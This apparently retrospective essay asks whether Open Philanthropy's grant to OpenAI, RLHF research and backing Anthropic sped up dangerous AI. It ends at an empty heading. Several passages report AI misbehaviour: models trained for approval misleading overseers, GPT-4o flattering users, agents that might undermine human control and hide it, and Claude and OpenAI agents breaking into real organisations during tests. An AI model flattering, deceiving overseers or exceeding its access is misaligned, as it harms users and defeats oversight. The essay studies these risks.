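In May 2026 the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original non-profit structure. The verdict is therefore not evidence about whether Open Philanthropy's decision was sound or what effect the grant had.

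OpenAI's leaders say they realised in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise. Open Philanthropy published its reasons for the grant in March 2017, so OpenAI's leaders may have known by then, or been about to learn, that the non-profit structure it was supporting would not last. Karnofsky's reported irritation in September suggests that the change surprised him. This partly excuses Open Philanthropy's decision, but it also makes the grant's true prospects look worse.

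Michigan Public (2026) reports that a lawyer for OpenAI argued that Musk's donations came with no strings attached and that he therefore had no charitable trust to enforce. The court did not decide the point, but a funder in 2017 could have foreseen that kind of argument and put its most important expectations into a contract.

In October 2025 OpenAI completed its conversion to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The non-profit kept about 26% and Microsoft held 27%, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company and has a committee that oversees safety company-wide. Critics of the grant can cite the Foundation's small stake and defenders can cite its control, but either fact could bear on the grant's effect only if Open Philanthropy's involvement helped bring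 it about. The Foundation credits the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who reviewed the plan for a year, with strengthening its governance.

Likewise, any pause in OpenAI's training of new models counts in the grant's favour only if OpenAI would have kept training them without the people or rules that the grant helped to put in place. A pause cannot show what Open Philanthropy should have expected in 2017.

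In September 2026 Christiano, one of the grant's original advisers, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He puts the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", which is much like the hope behind the grant.

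The statement is evidence about the danger today. It does not cover the grant or his earlier role at OpenAI, and his new seat is little evidence of what Karnofsky's achieved. In the more relevant discussion beneath it, one commenter wrote that affiliation with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter, to behave with less integrity. If so, the endorsement did harm that no estimate of acceleration includes.

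Christiano also confirmed there that he had signed OpenAI's standard leaving agreement, which restricted criticism of the company. He says he owns no OpenAI shares. Other former employees may have signed the same agreement, so their silence is poor evidence about whether the partnership worked.

### How the four claims stand

A bad outcome followed the grant, at least by the standards of people who worry about AI risk. Open Philanthropy hoped to make OpenAI safer, but one of OpenAI's own board members now sees the company as part of an industry running an unacceptable risk.

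Nobody has shown that the grant made things worse. The money and the endorsement probably sped up the development of powerful AI a little, and the board seat that came with the grant may have made OpenAI a little more careful. Either effect could be larger. Anyone confident that the grant was good or bad on balance is probably judging OpenAI as a whole and assuming the same verdict applies to the grant.

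The claim that the grant's expected effect was negative in 2017 is stronger than its defenders admit, but still unproven. OpenAI's leaders had strong incentives to commercialise and were coming to believe that donations would not be enough. But the $30 million bought Open Philanthropy a vote and inside information at an organisation it correctly expected to become extremely important. A small chance of changing a major decision there could have justified the price.

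Open Philanthropy's decision had faults that anyone could have pointed out at the time. The funder relied on advisers who worked for OpenAI, published nothing about acceleration and mentioned no safeguard for OpenAI's non-profit status. It also disclosed its ties, consulted outsiders and said in advance how it would judge the partnership, although the test was loose. The grant would pass if OpenAI seemed to be "a significant positive force" against AI risk, or if Open Philanthropy was helping it to become one. The faults justify asking for more independent advice and firmer conditions next time, but they are far from enough to justify excluding everyone involved from future decisions.

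## Did safety research on human feedback speed up dangerous AI?

The accusation against the safety researchers behind RLHF is more direct than the one against Open Philanthropy, a funder that tried to influence other people's research. The RLHF researchers did the work themselves, and AI companies now use their method, or something built on it, as a standard part of making chatbots. But critics still have to show how much worse chatbots would have been without RLHF, and how long somebody else would have taken to develop it.

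### How people's preferences train a model

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. This makes it fluent but not especially helpful. Given a question, it may reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common online. Developers usually then have people write good answers and train the model to imitate them, which is called supervised training. In RLHF, the model then writes several answers to the same request, and people choose the ones they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers. Finally, they adjust the language model by trial and error so that its answers score higher, with a penalty if its writing changes too much from how it wrote before RLHF.

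The reward model usually learns its scores from a simple formula:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(score of A − score of B)</sup>)

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Developers train the model to make these predictions match people's actual choices as closely as possible.

People can often recognise an answer that is better than any they could write, so RLHF can train a model to give better answers than the examples people wrote for it. But it rewards answers that people like, which aren't always true or good for them.

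### Why safety researchers developed it

Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) credits Christiano with foundational work on RLHF. He did not expect the simple version of RLHF to be enough. He thought people would struggle to judge the consequences of a powerful system's actions, and that such a system might behave well only until it could overpower them. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he explains that he worked on RLHF to encourage and enable work on fixing these problems.

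Several proposed fixes require a model to learn from human judgements. In one, called debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. In another, called amplification, AI assistants help a person with parts of a question that is too hard to answer alone. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, and most of the machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to before 2017 thought learning from them was impractical. OpenAI's first experiment, published that year, suggested it was practical, because a simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons.

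Irving, who also wanted to move on to debate, started a larger team in 2018 to apply RLHF to language models. After he left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021. The company released InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, in January 2022, and ChatGPT that November.

"Developing RLHF" therefore covers several decisions. In 2017 the researchers were training simulated figures that had no commercial value. By 2020 they were preparing a method for OpenAI's products, and its commercial effect was much easier to foresee. Someone can criticise the later work without thinking the first experiment was a mistake.

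### The argument after ChatGPT

Christiano published his defence in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch. He argued that RLHF still mattered little to AI companies' profits, because supervised training worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many of the obvious problems. He also argued that the more commercially important RLHF became, the more certain it was that others would have developed it anyway.

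Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum where the essay appeared, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he credited it with most of ChatGPT's success. He also estimated that by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value, ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have.

Christiano accepted that someone could reasonably call ChatGPT's release "a really destructive decision", but he attributed its impact mainly to things other than human feedback. OpenAI had trained it to talk with ordinary users and made it easy to try, whereas GPT-3 was a tool for developers. The underlying model had also improved. Christiano thought the most important factor was that the public had not noticed how good language models had become, and that GPT-4's release would probably have made people notice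 if ChatGPT had not.

### Would supervised training have done as well?

Ngo sides with Habryka in *What just happened?* and cites OpenAI's results for InstructGPT. The people OpenAI hired to compare answers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Better training had apparently made up for a more than hundredfold difference in size.

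Beth Barnes, who founded the AI-testing organisation METR, objected that OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on labellers' judgments, so it was probably fitted too closely to their tastes. That would make labellers more likely to prefer its answers. OpenAI partly answered this objection by reporting that labellers who had supplied no training data also preferred InstructGPT. But those labellers were comparing answers for OpenAI, and customers might have chosen differently. Ngo finds Barnes's objection plausible but doesn't think it changes his point much.

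A bigger problem with using this result against Christiano is that the larger model may not have had supervised training. The sentence Ngo quotes from OpenAI calls it simply GPT-3, and Ngo adds in brackets that it had received supervised training. If it was the ordinary GPT-3, the result shows that InstructGPT's whole training process improved the model more than extra size did, but not that RLHF was better than supervised training, because InstructGPT had both.

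Two other OpenAI models offer a closer comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that reviewers had rated highly, and used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests suggesting a real but modest difference between them. This comparison is still imperfect, because OpenAI may have used different data for the two models. The imitation method, which was Christiano's alternative to RLHF, also relied on human ratings, so both methods count as RLHF under a broader definition that some people use.

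One participant in the discussion guessed that the two methods produce typical answers of similar quality but that RLHF is better at preventing bad ones, which matter a great deal when a company decides whether to release a product. Habryka thought that earlier chatbots failed mainly because their makers could not stop them from saying controversial things.

Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in February 2023, as an example of what companies would have had without RLHF. It called itself Sydney and insulted and threatened some of its users, and Habryka described it as "economically unviable". Ngo makes much the same argument. However, Habryka was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. Another participant pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, both trained without RLHF, did not. Microsoft may simply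 have done its supervised training badly.

On this evidence, Christiano probably goes too far when he says that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without RLHF. RLHF probably made it easier to release a chatbot to millions of people without constant embarrassment. But Habryka's claim that RLHF explains most of ChatGPT's success is also unproven. One participant thought journalists and investors would have been just as excited by a free, easy-to-use chatbot trained with cruder methods. Another had tested text-davinci-002 in conversation, found it unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out.

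### Would someone else have used it soon?

Habryka noted that no capabilities-focused lab except Anthropic had set up its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he discounted Anthropic because many of its staff came from OpenAI. He gave the interval as a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which makes his point stronger.

Christiano replied that the team behind ChatGPT would have used RLHF or something equally good without encouragement from safety researchers. He thought its leader was John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Habryka objected that Schulman was himself motivated by safety. Ngo's account supports both of them. Schulman had co-written an early paper on AI safety, and he presented WebGPT, ChatGPT's direct predecessor, as an alignment project, arguing that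 a model that could look things up would be more honest. But most of his work was on reinforcement learning, and his interest in safety doesn't show that he would otherwise have ignored a useful technique.

DeepMind and Anthropic also built assistants with RLHF. DeepMind built Sparrow, while Anthropic's first paper described training an assistant to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", and a later one added RLHF. As Ngo points out in *What just happened?*, alignment researchers led all three companies' efforts, with Irving in charge of Sparrow. The people who would have built a chatbot anyway were therefore partly the same community, so three companies using the same method within a short time is weaker evidence than it would normally be that none of them was essential.

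A remark by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, is more useful evidence of what an AI company might have done without that community. He recalled expecting Sparrow to fail because "just using RL seemed too easy", and concluded that a real chatbot needed RLHF. If the head of a company famous for reinforcement learning did not expect it to work, others might have taken a while to try it. But DeepMind was already using human feedback to teach characters in virtual worlds to follow instructions. Leike, Ngo and another member of its safety team did some of this work in 2019, and a larger group later did similar work. The idea would probably have reached language models eventually.

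Google built LaMDA, a conversational model, without RLHF, but did not open a chatbot based on it to the general public until 2023, after ChatGPT had become very popular. LaMDA is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot without RLHF would have started the same race.

Habryka also complained that defenders of RLHF had changed their story. He said they had earlier told him it was plausible or likely that the work would not happen without them. Christiano answered that he had always expected RLHF to arrive sooner or later, and that getting it earlier let researchers start on the next problem. This position is consistent, but it means that the benefits and the harms both depend on how much earlier RLHF arrived.

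This evidence does not establish the length of the delay. A few weeks seems too short given Hassabis's surprise and the long gap after GPT-3, but a decade seems too long given how many reinforcement-learning specialists were looking for uses for their methods.

### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Christiano at first thought the $10 billion figure was totally unreasonable. It seemed to him that Habryka was assigning such large effects to single events that their sum would exceed all the variation in AI investment. He argued that OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions and better computer chips must also have mattered.

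Habryka based his figures on an estimate that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending within companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought this could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of the variation depended on how well products did. By these estimates, $50 billion to $125 billion depended on product performance, and $10 billion is 8% to 20% of that.

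Christiano said he could probably accept $10 billion out of such a large total. He also corrected his own objection. Many events can each have an effect of $10 billion, because some push investment up and others push it down. One hundred independent influences of that size would typically move the total by √100 × $10 billion = $100 billion, not $1,000 billion.

The two still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive as a result. The last row of the table is an illustration. Habryka said RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano gave no figure, so the table's 10% is an assumption.

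| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration caused by ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| Share of that due to RLHF | 10% (assumed) | 50% |
| Acceleration due to RLHF | about 1–3 days | 4–8 weeks |

Habryka's figure for ChatGPT is higher partly because he thought the new money would go more directly into building powerful AI than most AI investment does. He guessed this made the new money three to five times as harmful. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race.

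Christiano's estimate of the effect of his own work is close to the illustration. In a footnote he added to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He admits that in some sense this is a large effect for one person.

Total investment matters more than either of them allowed for. Another participant calculated that a company investing $50 billion in a year could hire about 55,000 people, at $300,000 each plus $600,000 for equipment. That seemed implausible, and the participant suggested $50 billion for all the major companies together. If total investment was that low, an extra $10 billion would increase it by 20%. Christiano had estimated that a 2–5% increase would speed things up by one or two weeks, so a proportional estimate for 20% would be eight to ten weeks, which is within Habryka's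 range. But a single chatbot would also be less likely to raise such a small total by $10 billion.

Later events support Habryka's view of ChatGPT's importance more than his view of RLHF's. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application on record. Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half. Yet GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. If Christiano is right that GPT-4 would have drawn the public's attention anyway, ChatGPT brought that attention forward by only those few months. He may be wrong, because GPT-4 reached most people through ChatGPT and might have attracted far less attention as another tool for developers.

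Neither range includes every harm that worried Habryka. He expected regulation to be much harder with Google and Microsoft both committed to the race. Another participant thought large companies might welcome rules that hurt smaller rivals, and that alarming progress would increase public support for regulation.

### Does holding back build up an overhang?

Christiano had another reason for thinking the acceleration did little harm. Without RLHF, he argued, people would have underestimated AI for longer, so spending would have started lower and then risen faster as they rushed to catch up. He preferred a world in which training the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to one in which it cost $1 billion, because the cheaper system would leave more room for a sudden increase in scale. He also expected most useful safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to being dangerous.

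Even on his account, acceleration would still do some harm. He thought these effects would "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing down. If they cancelled 80% of the benefit, accelerating AI by eight weeks would do as much harm as accelerating it by 1.6 weeks without an overhang.

The argument implies that early investment uses up the easy gains, so later progress slows. Christiano predicted this for systems that use language models to carry out tasks, writing that more investment in them now would significantly slow progress later.

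Hardware spending has shown little sign of such a slowdown. In *What just happened?*, Ngo cites figures showing that AI investment made up 39% of US real economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. Investors have also paid to expand the hardware supply, which was supposed to limit early spending. Ngo mentions a fund that put $400 million into removing a bottleneck in chip production.

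These figures still can't show what would have happened without the early spending. Suppose investment doubles every year from $10 billion in 2023, reaching $80 billion in 2026. If the boom had begun a year later and followed the same path, investment would have reached only $40 billion by 2026. If companies had rushed to catch up, it might have grown faster and reached $80 billion by then anyway. Both scenarios fit the spending we observe. Ngo therefore calls the argument about hardware unfalsifiable in some sense, since its defenders can always imagine an alternative worse than the present.

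He also objects to how broadly people used the argument. A sudden jump is a danger only if some inputs pile up while others hold progress back. Safety advocates at various times defended speeding up algorithmic progress, investment and public understanding of AI. They assumed each time that something else would remain scarce, but those assumptions can't all be true at once.

Christiano's recent views make the argument harder to defend. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he writes that once AI systems can do all AI research, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade or so. Early spending was supposed to make the transition more gradual, but he now thinks an abrupt one is a real possibility. It would also start with far more hardware in place than if investment had grown slowly. He could reply that the transition would have been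 even more abrupt without the early spending, or that researchers have used the intervening years well. Marks, who defends much of Christiano's work on RLHF, concedes in the comments on Ngo's essay that the overhang arguments seem "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

### Could the work have waited?

Christiano volunteered a criticism of his decision to work on RLHF that was unrelated to ChatGPT. He had wanted RLHF mainly as a step towards debate and similar methods, but most of that follow-up work did not go well with models as large as GPT-3 and seems to have started working only later. Safety researchers could have left RLHF for others to develop and worked in the meantime on approaches suited to smaller models. He had expected the more advanced methods to show interesting results on Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he underestimated the necessary model size by a factor of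 roughly 100.

That criticism relies on hindsight about how research methods scale, but not about how the AI race turned out, so it would be just as strong if ChatGPT had failed. It also lowers the estimated benefit of developing RLHF early, because having it early is worth less if nobody can take the next step.

Others saw part of this before ChatGPT. One participant in an earlier discussion of RLHF suggested that safety researchers leave it to companies, which would need it for their products anyway, and work on problems it could not solve. The participant had not thought about the idea much and did not fully endorse it. Habryka says he had been arguing for about two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. He remembers Christiano thinking a large effect was unlikely, because companies would already have been working on RLHF if it were so valuable. Habryka admits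 he may be misremembering, but some of their exchanges were in writing and could be checked. His warnings came after the 2017 experiment but early enough to influence InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

Christiano thought the best argument for a negative impact was that safety-minded people had helped to train language models in the first place. RLHF was part of the reason they helped. According to Ngo, Amodei justified the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-3 in significant part by saying that alignment research needed stronger models. Amodei told Hao that he wanted a model good enough to discuss human values with people and learn from their feedback. Irving recalled that when the researchers struggled to make models follow instructions, they decided to "just make the language models stronger". As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed this strategy within OpenAI.

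If the demands of RLHF research helped bring about GPT-3, that may have sped up AI more than RLHF itself did. But OpenAI had other reasons to build bigger models. Ngo believes that Amodei also wanted to extend the company's lead over China, so OpenAI might have built GPT-3 anyway.

### What happened to the safety benefits

Whether RLHF research was net-negative depends on its safety benefits as well as how much it sped up AI. Christiano claimed that RLHF fixed basic alignment problems and helped people work on harder ones. Critics replied that it might hide problems instead, because a model trained for approval learns to look good. Christiano thought RLHF would make such failures easier to study by producing realistic examples of models that mislead their overseers.

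In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company said that an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The episode illustrates RLHF's basic weakness, and critics can fairly point out that OpenAI released the model to the public before correcting it. But it also gave researchers a clear failure to study in a system that was easy to withdraw.

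By September 2026 Christiano was more worried about a related danger. He writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* that companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could motivate the agents to undermine human control and hide that they had done so. He thinks recent incidents suggest that the danger is no longer only theoretical. He had described much the same danger in 2023, so the statement shows that his concern has grown rather than that he has changed his mind about RLHF. His warning is about reinforcement learning in general, which can reward a system for completing a task without anyone judging its answers. RLHF gave companies early experience of applying reinforcement learning to language models, but they had plenty of commercial reasons to try that anyway.

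Ngo argues that researchers never really developed the more advanced methods that RLHF was supposed to lead to. Anthropic instead had AI systems do more of the judging, starting with a method that replaced much of the human feedback with feedback from a model. He suspects that the company now relies too heavily on AI help to know reliably whether its models are deceiving it. He says that OpenAI tried only twice to develop more principled methods of overseeing AI, and that neither attempt went very well.

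Marks, who works on this problem at Anthropic, thinks Christiano was right to start with RLHF. He argues that without a simple method for comparison, researchers can't tell whether a complicated one such as debate works because of the debate or only because it also uses human judgements. He also thinks much of what has gone better than it might have is due to building AI from language models, which write out their reasoning in readable words and are somewhat useful for work that no automatic test can check. How much RLHF contributed is unclear, and neither advantage proves that the methods will work on much more capable systems.

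### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Whether RLHF beat supervised training in 2022 is a factual question that OpenAI could largely answer by publishing comparisons of models with the same size and data, including how often each gave answers bad enough to stop a release. The predictions Habryka and Christiano made before ChatGPT are also on record.

Judging the counterfactual means estimating how soon another company would have used RLHF and whether a weaker chatbot would have started the same race. Internal plans from Google or DeepMind could narrow these estimates. The overhang argument also depends on a counterfactual, because it compares the actual boom with one that never happened.

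The largest disagreement is about whether learning from human judgement will ever be able to control a system more capable than its judges. Christiano accepts that if his whole approach to alignment can't work, this would be "a pretty powerful argument against RLHF", mostly because the benefits wouldn't be real. If each month of acceleration adds 0.02 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, as in the estimate for the OpenAI grant, Habryka's upper figure of eight weeks would add just under 0.04 points. RLHF would be net-positive if it reduced the risk by more than that, and net-negative if it achieved nothing for safety, even on Christiano's figure of a few days. People who agree fairly closely about ChatGPT may therefore still disagree about whether RLHF was net-positive.

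Both men wanted to reduce the risk from AI, so differences in values explain less of the dispute than its tone suggests. But values do affect what a careful researcher should have done without knowing the answer. Christiano thinks it is unwise to slow AI down by refusing to make it do what people want. He compares this to opposing a better tax system so that the public will hate taxes more. Someone who puts more weight on avoiding harm than on doing good could accept all his estimates and still think that researchers should not have prepared RLHF for OpenAI's products while its safety benefits were so uncertain.

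## Was backing Anthropic net-negative, and has the answer changed?

In 2021, Dario Amodei and colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. People worried about AI risk gave the company much of its early support. Wealthy donors to AI safety invested in its first funding round, career advisers recommended it to engineers, and some researchers joined because they thought it was the best place to make AI safer.

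Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the theory behind Anthropic. The company would build advanced AI carefully, publish its safety methods and show that responsible practices were possible. Rivals would then adopt its methods and match its standards to compete for staff and customers. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it could make the overall risk from AI lower than if Anthropic did not exist. He wrote this more than five years after the founding, so his account may be neater than the original theory.

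Anthropic's earlier statements were more cautious about leading the field. In March 2023 it said it did not want to speed up capabilities progress. One of its main early investors reportedly believed it had a policy of not advancing the frontier, although some employees later said it had never explicitly committed to this. Amodei now argues that the Race to the Top works better if Anthropic leads, and admits that leading also accelerates the field.

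### Why critics think it made things worse

The critics' main argument is that one more strong competitor makes every company hurry. Karen Hao reports that Anthropic's founders felt they were "on a clock" because the cost of training the best models was rising so fast that newcomers would soon be unable to catch up. In 2023 Anthropic told potential investors that it planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Amazon later invested $8 billion in the company.

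Anthropic's products also moved ahead of ChatGPT in some respects, such as how much text they could take in at once and, in 2024, operating a web browser. One critic who lists these releases concedes that none was a major advance on the state of the art. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding a model back.

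Some critics worry more about Anthropic's influence on people who care about safety. They think the company persuades such people to accept large salaries, keep quiet about their doubts and help build stronger models. One critic suspects that its reputation for safety may also reassure politicians who would otherwise pass stricter laws. These harms are hard to measure, but they could be larger than the harm from acceleration.

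Critics also blame Anthropic's founders for GPT-3, which several of them helped build at OpenAI. Backing Anthropic can't have caused GPT-3, which came out in 2020, before Anthropic was founded. But the founders' earlier push for bigger models is relevant to what backers should have expected from them.

### Compared with which world?

One defender asks critics to imagine that OpenAI and Google were the only frontier AI companies. In that case, researchers might have done less to test models for dangerous behaviour, and the field might not be expecting such large sums for safety work. The defender is unsure whether Anthropic has done good overall, but insists on comparing it with the industry that would probably have existed without it, since a world with no AI industry is not a realistic alternative.

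Critics answer that the founders could have looked for allies and resisted scaling inside OpenAI, even if they lost their jobs for it. They add that if only openly reckless companies had built these systems, the recklessness would at least have been clear. These alternatives fit the minimal-rewrite rule less well than one in which investors declined to buy shares, because a campaign against scaling would also have needed other people to listen.

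Even critics who think Anthropic is more careful than its rivals can consistently call it net-negative. One guessed that if an average AI company does 100 units of harm for each dollar it spends, Anthropic does 75. The net effect then depends on how much of Anthropic's spending its rivals would otherwise have done:

effect per dollar = 100 × (share that rivals would otherwise have spent) − 75

| Share that rivals would otherwise have spent | Net effect of each dollar Anthropic spends |
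|---|---|
| 0% | −75 |
| 50% | −25 |
| 75% | 0 |
| 100% | +25 |

Without Anthropic, some of its money, chips and engineers would certainly have gone to other companies. But its success may have drawn new investors into AI and pushed rivals to spend more. If each dollar Anthropic spends leads rivals to spend an extra 20 cents and replaces none of their spending, the effect is −95.

The table leaves out any influence on how rivals behave, which is what the backers were betting on. Suppose rivals together spend four dollars for every dollar Anthropic spends, and Anthropic's example makes their spending 5% less harmful. That would prevent 4 × 5 = 20 units of harm, nearly canceling the −25 in the second row. A 10% improvement would prevent 40 units and make Anthropic net-positive. The critic who supplied the figures of 100 and 75 also saw a substantial chance that Anthropic was the most harmful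 company, because of the false sense of security it creates.

Another defender compares budgets, using figures of about $200 billion for the world's spending on capabilities and $0.1 billion for AI safety. A company that added $10 billion to capabilities and $0.9 billion to safety would increase capabilities spending by 5% and safety spending tenfold. A critic replied that more than two decades of alignment research had produced little, and that its findings can help capabilities too. The budget comparison doesn't answer this, because ten times as much safety research is worth having only if the research works. A 5% increase in capabilities spending could also still matter if there is very little time.

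### What the early investors changed

Backing Anthropic was a smaller decision than founding it. One of its first investors argued in an online discussion that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start in most alternative worlds. He tried to imagine a world where he had not invested and did not find it "obviously better", though he allowed that the difference might be "yet to reveal itself".

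If he is right about the venture capitalists, his money hardly affected the race. The profits could still do good, because he spends the proceeds of his AI investments on AI safety. The first round valued Anthropic at about $1 billion, and by 2025 it was planning a round at $170 billion. An early stake would have grown up to 170-fold, before dilution from later rounds. A critic who counts the investors' contribution to the race should also count whatever safety work those profits pay for.

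But the early money was probably not quite as replaceable as he suggests. He also believes that the founders did not want venture capitalists' profit motive to shape their early strategy, and that safety-minded investors may have helped recruit the first staff. If so, these investors gave Anthropic something ordinary ones could not, and they bear more responsibility for what it became, good or bad.

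Anthropic invited another person to invest in its first round, but he declined. He did not want to signal that starting another AI company was a good idea or that its leaders would be careful enough, and he feared that owning shares would bias him. As with the OpenAI grant, the endorsement could matter even if others would have supplied all the money.

The profits also give donors to AI safety a financial interest in Anthropic's success, which is a conflict of interest whether or not anyone has acted on it. One newcomer to the field had heard a few people complain that they felt less free to advocate safety policies in public for fear of affecting Anthropic, though this is only hearsay.

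### Does restraint count as a benefit?

Critics and defenders can each list events that seem to prove them right. However alarming or admirable an event looks, it should change the verdict only if it was more likely on one view than on the other, just as a bad result is evidence of a careless decision only if carelessness makes that result more likely.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out that November, and Anthropic began releasing Claude the following year, once the gap between Claude and public models had narrowed. Defenders say Anthropic gave up the chance to be first with a popular chatbot. A critic could reply that nobody knows how well Claude would have sold, and that the restraint ended when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Still, a company that cared only about winning would have been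 less likely to wait, so the delay is fair evidence that Anthropic was sincere about safety in 2022.

Holding Claude back made Anthropic less harmful than it could have been, but it is not evidence that the world was better off with Anthropic than without it. Without the company, there would have been no Claude to hold back, unless the same people had built something similar elsewhere. The same is true of Mythos, a later model that, by Amodei's account, Anthropic held back from February to June 2026. Restraint is a benefit of Anthropic's existence only if it leads other companies to hold back too, or if Anthropic's staff would otherwise have built the same models at a less careful company.

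### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied developing stronger models to stronger safeguards and included a pledge to pause if the safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in a rewrite that took effect in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Critics had warned that this could happen. One wrote in 2023 that such policies let companies promise more than they delivered, and another said in 2025 that Anthropic could change its policy at any time. Defenders can reply that if Anthropic paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead. That may be a good reason for the new policy, but anyone could have given it in 2023, when supporters were saying that one benefit of the old policy was that it made a pause more likely.

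The change was considerably more likely if the critics were right, and it should lower anyone's trust in Anthropic's voluntary promises. An employee who joined in 2021 had written that a severe or wilful violation of the policy would be a reason to quit. Another commenter asked what could count as a violation if the company was free to rewrite the policy whenever it became too burdensome. Defenders of Anthropic who had relied on the pledge should now base their case on something else, such as the company's research or its influence on the law.

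### Military contracts and break-ins

In November 2024, Anthropic, Amazon and the data company Palantir agreed to supply Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies. Anthropic later won a $200 million defence contract. Critics fear that Claude could help select people to kill, and that Anthropic would know little about it because the work is classified. Defenders can answer that the armed forces of democracies will use AI anyway and are better off with a careful supplier.

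OpenAI won a similar contract, so the American military would probably have had an advanced model without Anthropic. A careful company that wanted democracies to stay ahead or a company that just wanted the money might have signed. The contracts are therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic has raised or lowered the risk of catastrophe. Someone who thinks no safety company should do military work can still object to them on moral grounds.

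In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests of their hacking skills. Critics can say that a company founded for safety failed to contain its own systems, while defenders can point out that it made the failure public. But any company testing such capable models risked a break-in, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that similar incidents happened across the industry. The disclosure is only slightly better evidence for the defenders, because OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face earlier that month and people were already looking for such cases.

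The incidents weaken one argument for backing Anthropic, that its care would keep its own models from causing accidents. They don't show that it was more careless than its rivals, which would require comparing how many such tests each company ran and how thoroughly each looked for break-ins afterwards.

### Have rivals copied its standards?

Both sides agree that Anthropic's influence on other companies matters, and it is the easiest part of the bet to test. OpenAI and DeepMind published safety frameworks similar to the Responsible Scaling Policy soon after it appeared. Defenders see this as an example of the Race to the Top.

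The British government had also asked leading AI companies to describe such policies before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Companies may have complied to please the government, to head off stricter laws, or because they had the same worries as Anthropic. One critic says that Anthropic's policy staff had lobbied British and American officials for these frameworks, and that the lobbying led to the government's request. If so, Anthropic had real influence, but the critic thinks it did harm because the frameworks were weaker than established standards for managing risk and made voluntary rules look sufficient.

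The two sides could therefore agree that Anthropic changed its rivals' policies and still disagree about whether the change did good or harm. To settle that, they would have to judge what governments and companies would have done otherwise. A weak framework was probably an improvement if the alternative was no framework, but it may have been worse than nothing if the alternative was a binding law.

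In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes a more everyday kind of influence. When people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. His account is plausible, but he is the person with the most reason to believe it, and he doesn't name a practice or a company in it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want Anthropic to hire them, which would give rivals a false impression of what attracts good staff.

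thezvi has a more basic objection. Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence as well as to raise standards, so it encourages its rivals to do both. If its best standards are still far too low, pulling everyone up to them is a poor return for a faster race. And as Amodei concedes in a footnote, a company can raise standards to some extent without being in the lead.

### The slowdown of late 2026

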